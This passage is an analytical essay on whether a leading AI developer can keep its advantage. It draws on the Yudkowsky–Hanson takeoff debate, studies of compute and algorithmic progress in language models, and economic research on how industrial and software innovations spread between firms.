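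In the first case, a leader seven days ahead can shut down its competitors or restrict their growth. In the second, nobody solves 90 percent of a hard problem before somebody else has solved 88 percent of it. Selling an improvement also pays better than hiding it. Yudkowsky compared this to Stephen King, who sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers instead of keeping it for himself.

He still leaned towards the first case, but now mainly because he expected self-improvement to produce such large gains that the other conditions would hardly matter. In an example he considered too extreme, a trick produces superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it, and the runner-up is unlikely to find it in that time. The variety of AI designs had become a lesser reason, and he respected Hanson's argument that it might not last. He had also noticed that chess programs improved faster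 once people shared their code. Together these persuaded him that a world of many competing AIs was "not completely unthinkable".

Hanson became more dismissive of the local scenario. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em* that Luke Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that it looks like "a super-villain comic book plot". He objected that in sixty years of AI research, a system's overall design had mattered only modestly to how well it worked.

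### Shared designs, separate training

In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that if AI projects still had incompatible designs when one AI took off, its improvements would definitely stay with that AI. Convergence on the transformer has since removed much of the variety in designs. A better way of training transformers can now help with speech, images and text, and engineers at another company can often use it without redesigning their own system. Convergence doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's argument from strong returns, which doesn't depend on variety.

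Language models also improved for years in a way Yudkowsky had thought unlikely. In 2008 he described a possible path on which programmers smoothly improve a system up to average human ability while it does little to improve itself. He said this would count somewhat against his view. It would count more heavily if systems went well beyond the smartest humans and still improved smoothly, because his analysis ruled that out. The part of the path up to average human ability supports Hanson on locality, since people made most of the improvements and could take what they learned to other teams.

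In 2023, a reviewer of the debate's predictions favored Yudkowsky on Cyc and Hanson on computing power, and gave Hanson a slight to large advantage overall. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one. Developers have instead needed enormous amounts of hardware for training, which makes it harder for one system to race ahead unnoticed. The reviewer also thought Hanson had clearly won on whether AIs can exchange what they have learned. Several readers disagreed, and one said he would have scored that question for Yudkowsky because developers mostly train each new model from scratch.

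Both sides had good evidence. Engineers reuse parts of trained networks. They have adapted BERT's internal representations of text to many other tasks, and they can connect an image network to a language model by training a fairly small link between them. Yudkowsky was wrong to think that AI might have to become very sophisticated before such exchanges were possible. But his critics' argument on this point also required one language model to be able to pick up what another had learned, which remains difficult unless the two are closely related.

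Engineers can merge two networks with the same layout by averaging their corresponding weights. This often works when different teams have adapted copies of the same trained model. It generally fails when the networks started from different random weights, even if they do the same job equally well.

Averaging the weights of two networks can erase a skill that both have learned. Suppose two networks each have two internal units, and both have learned to subtract *y* from *x*. In network A, the first unit carries *x* and the second carries *y*, and the output is the first minus the second. In network B, the units are the other way round, so the output is the second minus the first. If the weights are averaged, each unit carries half of *x* plus half of *y*, and both output weights are zero because +1 and −1 cancel, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

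An engineer could fix this by reordering B's units to match A's before averaging the two networks. A layer with 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orders, a number with more than 2,500 digits. There are shortcuts for finding a good match, but two large models trained on different data may not have units that correspond at all. Yudkowsky's apple example was close to the truth, since two networks can run the same code and still store what they have learned in ways that don't match.

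One reader in 2023 suggested a less technical reason why developers rarely combine language models: most models have learned the same things from very similar text, so there is little to gain. If one model has learned something that another hasn't, a developer can train the second on the relevant text or on the first model's answers. Merging also requires both sets of weights, so if a company keeps its weights private, other developers can't merge its model with theirs, even if the method works.

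Separate training weakens Yudkowsky's case in one respect. A company that trains its next model from new random weights can't directly carry over most of what its own old model learned. It does keep its data, code and experimental results, and the staff who understand them. A rival that also builds transformers could use much of this if it obtained it. The difficulty of transferring learning between networks therefore protects what a particular model has learned, but the company needs secrecy to protect its ability to build the next one.

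The company does have an advantage with its own old model, because it can use that model without restriction to write training data or test ideas for the new one. The barrier would give much more protection if an AI could keep improving its own weights without starting again. Its gains would then build up in the form that is hardest for other systems to absorb, as Yudkowsky expected.

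## The case that methods spread but compute keeps leaders ahead

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, because chips did more computation per dollar and researchers had found methods that needed less computation. Pilz and colleagues, who give these figures, assume in their basic model that everyone benefits from such savings. That assumption is close to Hanson's view, but they don't conclude that leads disappear, because a company that can afford more compute than its rivals benefits from the savings too.

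### Two effects of a shared improvement

A shared improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also raises the performance a given budget can achieve, so the developer with the largest budget can reach a level nobody has reached before (the performance effect).

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run and its rival spends $100 million, and neither budget changes. With today's prices and methods, training a model with ability X would cost $2 billion, and a harder ability, Y, would cost $20 billion. Shared improvements cut each cost to a quarter of its previous level every year. After six months X costs $1 billion, so the leader can train a model that has it. The rival must wait until X costs $100 million, about two years and two months from the start. By then Y costs $1 billion, so the leader can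 train a model that has Y too.

The rival in this example is always 20 months behind:

lag = log(ratio of budgets) / log(yearly gain in efficiency) = log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years

If efficiency improved tenfold a year instead of fourfold, the lag would shrink to one year. But the leader would still have ten times the compute and reach every new ability first.

A secret improvement acts like a larger budget. If the leader keeps private a method that halves the compute it needs, the rival's lag grows from 20 months to 26, then returns to 20 when the rival learns the method. Software can therefore add to a lead for a while, but the difference in spending sustains it.

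Leaders' budgets have grown quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If the leader in the example triples its spending every year and its rival's budget stays the same, the lag grows by about nine and a half months each year.

A larger budget matters less once performance is close to a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer gains almost nothing by spending more on that task, and cheaper methods let everyone else catch up. In a direct contest, though, a small lead can be very valuable. A trading firm that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit. A small improvement can also make a model useful for something new, as happened when language models first wrote well enough to run a chatbot. Pilz and colleagues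 expect the largest spender to face little competition in the market for a new use until costs fall.

### What 809 language models show

The example assumes that compute largely determines performance. Mertens and colleagues tested how well this holds for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the data came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. The researchers added proprietary models from other sources and collected figures for the amount of training text by hand from developers' pages and papers.

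Their regression, set out in the first section, uses the log-odds of the MMLU-Pro score after a correction for guessing. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. With a *β* of 0.789, ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

The same conversion as before, 10^(effect / *β*), turns the period and developer effects into compute factors and gives 7.5 for shared progress.

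That is a large gain for two years, but the best models' compute grew much faster. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 percent. The best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 percent with about 5,000 times the estimated compute. Mertens and colleagues divide the improvement between the two as follows (the parts don't quite add up to the total because of rounding). The factors in the last column come from the formula above.

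| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds | As a compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 | 5,000 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 | 7.5 |
| Difference between OpenAI and Meta | +0.3 | about 2 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 | about 1/44 |
| Total | +2.5 | |

GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict, so compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. The researchers also split each model's score into parts, and compute makes up 77 percent of Llama 2's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. In summary, they say compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

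Software matters far more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score at least 15 percent fell by a factor of 50 over the period, with shared progress and developer-specific efficiency contributing about equally. Nvidia and Microsoft, the most efficient developers by this measure, got about 61 times as much out of their compute as the baseline group of small developers.

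One company's models can also differ greatly in efficiency. After allowing for compute, date and developer, a model near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) is 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom (the 10th). On a test of difficult mathematics, the ratio is 186. Some of this probably reflects specialisation, since a model tuned for mathematics will look efficient on a mathematics test. But if a company's own models vary this much, it evidently can't apply its best methods reliably.

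Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

### How well the evidence supports the conclusion

The comparison between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 explains how the best models improved over about two years, but not why one company is ahead of another at a given moment. If two companies train models with equal compute, compute explains none of the difference between their models, even if it explains nearly all of both companies' progress since 2023.

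The developer effects could in principle answer that question, but they are least reliable for the companies that matter most. OpenAI's effect of 0.805 implies that it is about 10 times as efficient as a small developer. However, the standard error is 0.692, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one-fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient. The estimated effects for Anthropic and xAI are just as uncertain, and none of the three is statistically distinguishable from zero.

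The estimate of shared progress also depends heavily on which models are included. It falls from 7.5 to about 2, and is no longer distinguishable from zero, when the sample is limited to the 122 models from major developers. Using only the larger half of those models raises it to about 50.

Some of the compute figures are also uncertain because companies rarely disclose how large their proprietary models are. The researchers used size estimates from the website LifeArchitect for sixteen of these models. When they repeated the analysis without the sixteen, DeepSeek V3 became the best model in the last period, and compute remained the largest source of improvement over Llama 2.

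But the study seems to give V3 far too much compute. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 37 billion out of 671 billion according to DeepSeek. The study's figure of about 6 × 10²⁵ operations matches the standard formula applied to all 671 billion. Counting only the parameters in use gives about 3 × 10²⁴. If *β* stays the same, compute then explains about a quarter of V3's improvement over Llama 2, instead of the roughly four-fifths implied by the study's figure. This is only a rough correction, because recounting every such model in the data would change *β*. Still, it suggests that the study credits compute with gains that came from software. Mixture-of-experts is also a published technique, so part of those gains was open to everyone.

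Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on how much compute this takes. When they added the ten they had excluded, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, but it mattered less. The exclusion is a serious gap because most leading models released after the data end in March 2025 have been reasoning models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute, though each answer costs more to produce.

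The method also can't detect a short lead. It estimates a single effect for each developer over the whole two and a half years. Suppose the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, and a company finds every improvement four months before its rivals. At any moment, its rivals need only 1.4 times as much compute to match it. That difference would be very hard to see among models that differ by a factor of 41 within a single company. A four-month lead could still be valuable.

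Other companies' apparent efficiency, like Microsoft's, may come partly from another model. The study's definition of developer-specific efficiency includes "teacher models", whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller one. Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the smallest model from a major developer to pass the 15 percent mark, and its recorded compute corresponds to about 100 billion tokens of training, a twentieth of what Llama 2 received. It needed so little because Nvidia trimmed a larger model it had already trained, then trained what was left to imitate the original. Nvidia owned that teacher, but if a company learned from a competitor's model, the regression would still credit the savings to the company that copied it.

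The study therefore makes a good case that nobody could have reached the frontier of early 2025 with the compute of 2023, but it gives much weaker evidence that the leading companies' methods are about equally good.

### Methods that help the largest spender most

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Publishing a method like this can therefore increase the value of a large budget, rather than multiplying everyone's compute by the same amount.

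The researchers first changed one part of a small transformer at a time, such as its method for keeping track of word order. Most of these changes improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2, whatever the size of the model. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM with a transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but the changes together improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9.

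They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and fitted a curve to each:

reducible loss = *A* · *C*^(−*α*)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and the reducible part is what better training could still remove. The exponent *α* measures how quickly reducible loss falls as training compute grows. The researchers found an *α* of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, which means ten times the compute removes about 14 percent of an LSTM's reducible loss and about 19 percent of a transformer's. When Google published the transformer, small and large developers could both adopt it, but a tenfold advantage in compute then gave a larger advantage in performance than it had with the LSTM.

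The other improvement of this kind was a better way to divide compute between model size and training text. Developers who followed a 2020 formula made their models too large for the amount of text they used. A 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after its model, found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. The 2020 formula's error mattered little at the scale of the original experiments but more as compute budgets grew.

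The researchers estimate that, at the typical compute of notable models in 2023, the transformer gave a 352-fold gain over the LSTM, the Chinchilla correction a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they included a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, these come to roughly 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 percent of that total in logarithmic terms. A team working with the compute of the smallest experiments would have gained less than a factor of 100 over the same years, even with generous estimates for better data and other changes the researchers didn't test.

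The figure for 2023 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the estimate extends their results by nearly five orders of magnitude in compute. If the difference between the two values of *α* is 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves match the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations. The two scale-dependent improvements account for most of the gain across that range, so the finding that they dominate is more certain than the total.

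Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also describes many past improvements as scale-dependent. It treats this as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress won't work without limits on compute as well.

The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM keeps growing, but that alone does not put a small developer further behind every year. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63 percent in efficiency each year when measured against an LSTM, but the same models show a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. Once everyone uses transformers, a company with ten times its rival's compute still has ten times as much, though the published method has changed how much performance that difference produces.

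Epoch AI acknowledges that a few scale-dependent changes might explain much of the measured gain in efficiency, but none of these experiments varied the training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a comparison of the gains from better data with those from better model design. The model designs went from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an openly documented model, and the data went from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, to the much larger and better filtered collections available in 2025. Data appeared to matter more, although the article calls it a "naive interpretation" to say that data engineering explains most of the period's progress.

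If data explains most of the gains, the assumption that everyone shares them is weaker, because any team could have used the open datasets in that comparison, but outsiders can't use a frontier developer's private ones.

### Whether small models catch up anyway

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a permanent advantage in spending eventually stops mattering. They compare a leader with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both start with this budget, but the leader's grows about 3.6-fold each year. Both also benefit from cheaper hardware, which improves 1.4-fold a year, and from better methods, which improve 2.8-fold. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the leader's about fourteenfold.

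In their model, loss falls towards a floor of 1.7 that no amount of compute can get below:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 · *C*^(−0.155)

The leader gets close to the floor first and then has little left to gain, while the small developer keeps improving. With these inputs, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By then the leader would be spending more than $100 trillion on a single run. No company could afford that, but a leader that spent less would be easier to catch.

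The peak comes after

*t* = ln[ln(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ*g*ᵢ) / ln(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ)] / (*α* ln *g*ᵢ)

years, where *g*ₕ, *g*ₐ and *g*ᵢ are the yearly growth factors for hardware, methods and the leader's spending. A smaller *α* delays it. With a value of 0.057, from an earlier study of language models, the peak would come only after about nine or ten years.

A small difference in loss can still be noticeable. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer needs to tell, with 95 percent confidence, which of two models predicts it better. The amount is about 2.65 tokens divided by the difference in loss. This comes to only 13 tokens when the difference is at its peak and about 220 after twenty years, which is still no more than a long paragraph.

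The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues looked at commercial models costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens and found that the best of them had been catching up with the best at any price. But a large developer may have trained the cheap model a customer buys, so this is stronger evidence that access is spreading than that small developers can compete. For models trained on a fixed budget, the researchers had to use the number of parameters as a stand-in for compute. They call the result inconclusive, and the gap between these models and the best may have been constant or growing.

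They are also unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn from more than human writing. There is a limit to how well anything can predict a fixed body of text. But a model that practises on tasks and learns from its own attempts may acquire skills that the text doesn't contain, and nobody has shown that these skills approach a similar limit.

### When convergence depends on the measure

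Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson returned to the question with two colleagues in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* and found that whether a developer on a fixed budget catches up depends on how one measures ability. If the measure has an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100, the developer eventually catches up. If it has no limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

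They illustrate this with the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, which the evaluation organisation METR measures by how long the task takes a skilled person. In their example the leader's horizon doubles every seven months, an older estimate, and the developer on a fixed budget follows the same path at 55 percent of the speed. Their numbers give these results:

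| Years after starting level | Leader's horizon | Small developer's horizon | Leader's success on a one-hour task | Small developer's success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | about 14,000 hours | 67 hours | nearly 100% | 97% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. After ten years, a customer who needs one-hour tasks done would have little reason to pay for the leader's model, while a customer with a project that takes a person a year would have no alternative to it.

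Gains in reliability can also look small on a test but matter a lot in use. When a model is already right most of the time, halving its errors takes about 90 times the compute. Going from 99 percent to 99.9 percent adds less than one point to a score out of 100. But an operator who runs a million tasks a day would have 1,000 failures instead of 10,000, and might pay a lot for the difference.

Chess programs show that both outcomes can occur in one field. A chess program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so people who only want to beat human players gain nothing from a stronger one. But when two programs play each other, the stronger one still wins more often, however good both are. Pilz and colleagues expect a small lead to be worth a lot in direct contests like this, and an AI system that defends a computer network against another AI system is in a similar position.

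The convergence argument also assumes that small developers receive the field's new methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* acknowledges that leading companies may keep some of them private, but argues that measures with an upper limit still converge unless shared progress stops completely. That is correct in the long run, but secrecy can greatly delay convergence. Suppose the leader in the $1,000 example keeps every new method to itself, so that the small developer benefits only from cheaper hardware. The difference in loss then peaks after almost six years instead of three, at 0.55 instead of 0.20. After twenty years it is still 0.30, larger than it ever gets when methods spread.

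## How long software and industrial advantages lasted before AI

Since the 1960s, economists have studied how innovations spread, often by asking firms what their rivals knew and what it cost to copy a product. Their results mostly support Hanson's claim that firms fail to keep secrets, but rivals have often needed years to use what they learned.

### How quickly rivals find out

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a study of how fast technical information reaches a firm's rivals, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, so they would usually know about a three-year project by the time it was half finished. Details of what the product or process was and how it worked generally leaked within about a year.

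The figures came from the firms, and a firm can't always tell what its competitors know. The figures also measure only knowledge, and a rival that has learned how a new machine works still has to build one.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the delay using citations to scientific papers and finds longer delays than Mansfield did. Between American firms, the most common lag is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The two findings are compatible, because a company may hear about a discovery years before it does any work that cites it.

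### What copying costs

In 1981, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied copying using data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, a legal imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original and took about 70 percent as long (Mansfield 1984, in *R&D and Innovation*). The costs include research, factory equipment and the launch.

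Products varied a lot around these averages. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that for about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of what the innovator had spent. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, though the copy was no better. Making related products had often given the innovator know-how that its patents didn't disclose and its rivals couldn't easily get.

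For 14 of the 48 products, no imitator had appeared, so the researchers relied on the innovators' estimates. They also studied only products, and production methods may be easier to hide. Mansfield found that American companies hesitated to send new processes abroad because they could not easily tell whether foreign firms were copying those processes.

After a leak, an innovator's lead can last months or years, depending on how soon a rival acts. As a rough example using the leak and imitation figures, suppose a firm takes three years to bring a product to market, and a rival needs 70 percent of that time, or about 25 months, to imitate it. If the rival starts 15 months into the project, when it hears of the decision to develop the product, it launches about four months after the innovator. If it waits until a year after the innovator's launch, it launches about three years behind.

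Patents gave limited protection. Competitors imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products in the sample within four years. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent. The increase was 30 percent for drugs but only 7 percent for electronics and machinery. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper by disclosing what the firm had kept secret. In a broader survey, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) also found patents important in only a few industries. Firms in other industries could protect themselves through secrecy, by being first, or with marketing and customer service that imitators lacked.

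Mansfield also found that industries where copying is cheap tend to be less concentrated, which fits Hanson's view. But an innovation can favour large firms even if everyone can copy it. In a separate study of more than 65 innovations, Mansfield found that most new processes in chemicals and petroleum raised the minimum size at which a plant was efficient.

### Why adoption took a decade

Even when firms knew about a better method, they were often slow to adopt it. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, tracked the spread of twelve important innovations in the coal, steel, railway and brewing industries. It generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in an industry to start using a new technique. Firms adopted a technique sooner when it was more profitable and later when it required a larger investment. Large firms tended to adopt techniques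 before small ones.

Much of this delay came from heavy equipment. Replacing coke ovens is harder than installing a program, so the delays in the study are probably longer than those for software alone. The study is a better guide to software that requires a company to buy new machines, retrain its staff or reorganise their work.

### When rivals share on purpose

Some firms share their methods with competitors. In 1983 the economic historian Robert Allen introduced the term "collective invention" for this practice among ironmakers in Cleveland, a district in the north of England. According to Nuvolari's summary in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001), the ironmakers told one another how they had built their blast furnaces and how well the furnaces worked. Between 1850 and 1875 they made the furnaces taller and the air blown into them hotter in many small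 steps, which cut fuel use and costs.

Meyer describes similarly open discussion among the people who developed American mass-produced steel between 1866 and 1885 and personal computers between 1975 and 1985.

One patent holder controlled the best steam engine technology in Cornwall for three decades. James Watt patented an improvement to the steam engine in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800. The best earlier engines could raise 7 to 10 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal, while Watt's eventually raised 26 million. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners a third of their fuel savings and refused to license the invention to engineers who wanted to improve it. In the early nineteenth century, Cornish engineers began to share information about their engines, and a long run of further improvements followed. Watt's lead had lasted because of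 patent law, since the engineers who wanted to build on his design already knew how it worked.

Eric von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988) found more selective sharing among American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. Managers at the four largest firms and six others chosen at random told him they traded private know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up its equipment. He also interviewed managers at Quanex, chosen because people in the industry had named it as an exception, and it was the only firm that didn't report trading know-how.

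An engineer with a problem would phone someone he knew at another firm. The other engineer would help if the information was useful but not vital and the caller might be able to return the favour. A manager at Bayou Steel said, "How much is exchanged depends on what the other guy knows".

Von Hippel explained this with a simple model. Two firms each have one secret. A secret is worth *R* to a firm if its rival has it too, and *R* + Δ*R* if the rival doesn't. The table gives the total value to the firm in each case.

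| | Rival shares its secret | Rival keeps its secret |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares its secret | 2*R* | *R* |
| Firm keeps its secret | 2*R* + Δ*R* | *R* + Δ*R* |

In any single exchange, a firm gains by taking the rival's secret and keeping its own. But if the two deal repeatedly, both do better by trading whenever *R* is larger than Δ*R*. With *R* at 3 and Δ*R* at 1, each firm gets 6 if both share and 4 if neither does. If Δ*R* rises to 5, each still gets 6 if both share, but 8 if neither does.

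Aerospace engineers behaved much as the model predicts. They told von Hippel's students that they usually shared know-how freely, stopped when their companies were about to compete for an important government contract, and started again after the government awarded it. So firms are least likely to trade the knowledge that would help a rival most. One minimill kept a minor rolling technique to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton, until its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting.

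Von Hippel's interviews show that this kind of trading happens, but not how common it is. He couldn't check what managers told him about their trades. In pilot interviews, trading seemed widespread in aerospace but rare or absent among firms that worked with powdered metals. He also suspected that Allen's ironmakers had been trading rather than sharing with everyone, and had published only what was no longer worth keeping secret. Published papers can't settle this because they don't show what the ironmakers withheld.

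If the ironmakers did trade in this way, an outsider who read everything they published would still have been behind. Von Hippel suggested that some of what Mansfield counted as leakage might also have been trade, for which the firm got something in return.

### Shared methods and lasting profits

In *Diffusing New Technology without Dissipating Rents*, Bessen and Nuvolari (2017) asked why firms that shared their methods could keep earning high profits. They studied three nineteenth-century episodes, including the spread of the power loom in American cotton mills. In each, the new technology competed for at least a decade with an older, more expensive one.

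In their model, producers who still use the old method largely set the price. Suppose cloth sells for 10 cents a yard, which just covers the running costs of the old method. A modern mill spends 5 cents on running costs and 2 cents on equipment, so it makes 3 cents. If it finds a way to save another cent and tells a second modern mill, both make 4 cents. The price doesn't fall, because the modern mills together can't yet supply the whole market.

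In practice, it was hard to find enough people who could build, install and run the machines. William Gilmour, who designed the loom that came to dominate the industry, couldn't get his own to work until a weaver with experience of English looms showed him how. The Boston Manufacturing Company, which had patented a competing loom, charged other mills a one-time fee of $15 for each one they built, but made over $200 a year from each loom it used itself. The company soon stopped patenting and let its later improvements spread.

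Profits eventually fell despite the sharing. Around 1820 the company sold machinery for 50 percent more than its direct costs. Its successor's margin was 30 to 35 percent by 1830 and only 5 to 10 percent by the late 1830s, after the power loom had replaced handlooms. Manufacturers then patented most of their important inventions. Bessen and Nuvolari chose cases in which firms had shared, so their study doesn't measure how often firms do. But it does show that a group of firms can share its methods and keep a large advantage over everyone else for a decade or two.

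### What a firm needs in order to learn

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave a general account of such difficulties in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it, and argued that it depends mostly on what the firm already knows about the subject. A firm's research therefore helps it understand other people's inventions as well as produce its own.

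Economists had worried that a firm would do less research if its rivals could use the results. Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that these leaks also give the rivals a reason to do research, because without it they couldn't use what they learned. They tested the idea on American business units and found that the difficulty of learning in an industry helped explain how much its firms spent on research. This evidence is indirect, since research spending is a stand-in for the ability to learn.

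Mansfield had also noticed that firms that spent heavily on research tended to be quick to adopt technology that others had developed, and he described research as a window on what was happening elsewhere. Large firms may be better at both research and adoption, so the correlation doesn't prove that the research made them quicker to adopt.

A team that only downloads tools gets what those tools already do, which may be enough. A shop can use accounting software without employing a programmer because the supplier has built the specialist knowledge into it. But a team that wants to adapt a tool, find out why it fails or judge which of ten new methods is worth trying needs people who have done similar work. Without them, it also has little to offer engineers at other firms in exchange for their help. Free tools can therefore bring many teams up to the same basic level without enabling them to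 keep up with the leader beyond it.

### Evidence that leaders have pulled away

Even if knowledge leaks within a year or two, weaker firms may not catch up. *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), a study by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that leading firms pulled further ahead between 2001 and 2013. The study used company accounts from 24 countries and defined the leading firms as the most productive 5 percent in each industry worldwide. Output per worker grew by 2.8 percent a year at the leading manufacturers and 0.6 percent at the rest. In services the figures were 3.6 and 0.4 percent. At those rates, the leaders' advantage would grow by about 30 percent in manufacturing and 46 percent in services over twelve years.

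The top 5 percent can be different firms each year, so a growing gap doesn't mean that any one firm stayed ahead. A company can also look more productive because it has raised its prices. The researchers corrected for this as well as they could and still found a growing gap, but company accounts don't measure technology directly.

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argue in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2019) that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading firms to the rest. In their model, two firms compete in each industry, and the one behind can catch up through its own innovation or through knowledge that reaches it from the leader, much as in Gan's model of the leak rate. They compared four explanations for changes in the American economy since about 1980, such as rising profit margins and fewer new companies: slower diffusion of knowledge, lower corporate taxes, larger research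 subsidies and higher costs for new firms. Slower diffusion fitted the changes best.

However, Akcigit and Ates inferred the slowdown from its supposed effects rather than by observing leaks, and something outside their model could have caused the same changes. Mansfield came closer to observing leaks, but his survey is from the 1980s, so it doesn't show whether information still spread as quickly thirty years later.

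Companies have some reason to share less research than they could. *Back to Basics* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2019) examined 800,000 scientific publications by 4,090 American firms between 1980 and 2015, using patent citations to see who built on the research. Firms published more when they used the work in their own inventions and less when their rivals used it. The paper also notes that large firms appear to be moving from research towards development. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, this shift could also make those firms worse at learning from others.

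### Carr and Bessen on software

In 2003 the writer Nicholas Carr argued in "IT Doesn't Matter", an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, that computer systems were losing their value as a source of competitive advantage. He compared them to railways and electric power, which could put early users ahead but became an ordinary cost of doing business once everybody could buy them. He thought software was especially likely to follow this pattern because it is cheap to copy. Carr advised companies to spend less on computer systems and to let others take the risks of adopting new technology first.

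One of his examples was American Hospital Supply, which in the 1970s gave hospitals a system for ordering supplies electronically. For years the system helped it win and keep customers. Personal computers and open networks later let its competitors offer electronic ordering for less, and the old system became a burden.

John Seely Brown and John Hagel replied to Carr that the advantage had always come from changes in how a company worked, rather than from the computers themselves. Computers made these changes possible, they argued, but competitors found the changes harder to copy. Carr could accept much of this, since his claim was about the technology. But his advice to wait is risky if a firm needs years of practice to use a system well.

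In *Investing in the IT That Makes a Competitive Difference* (2008), Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson found that, after the mid-1990s, the gap between the best and worst performers grew more in American industries that spent heavily on information technology than in those that spent less. This is evidence against the idea that software had made firms more alike. The leading firms in these industries also changed rank more often, so a company could use software to get well ahead and then lose its position to another that used it better.

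The economist James Bessen thinks such upsets have since become rarer. In *The New Goliaths* (2022) he argues that large companies protect their positions by building complex software systems for their own use. Walmart is one of his main examples. Any shop could buy a bar-code scanner, but Walmart connected its sales records to its warehouses, lorries and suppliers, and organised its business around the information. It could then offer a huge range of goods and restock each shop according to what sold there. Competitors knew roughly what Walmart was doing but had trouble matching it.

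Bessen supports this with evidence that industries which employ more of their own software developers have become more concentrated, and that leading firms have been less likely to lose their positions since about 2000. It is hard to establish whether software caused these changes, because large companies can afford more developers and may also stay on top by buying competitors or having customers who can't easily leave. Still, Bessen's account explains how some companies can gain a lasting advantage from software even if Carr is right that it gets cheaper and easier to buy.

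### Copying one technique and copying a system

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers studied things of different sizes. Mansfield measured how long it took to copy one product, and von Hippel studied engineers who traded solutions to particular problems. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal compared whole companies, each of which combines thousands of techniques with its own data, staff and habits. A rival may be able to copy any one of these within a year or two and still not catch up with the company as a whole.

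Suppose a rival has a 90 percent chance of copying any one technique correctly, independently of the others. If a system works only when all thirty of its techniques are right, the rival's chance of copying it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. But if each technique is useful alone, the rival can expect to copy 27 of them and get most of the benefit. Leaks therefore do more to close a gap when the leader's methods work separately, which is also why Hanson cared about modular content and common standards. Still, a system can be hard to copy without earning its owner a lead, as Engelbart's connected set of tools shows.

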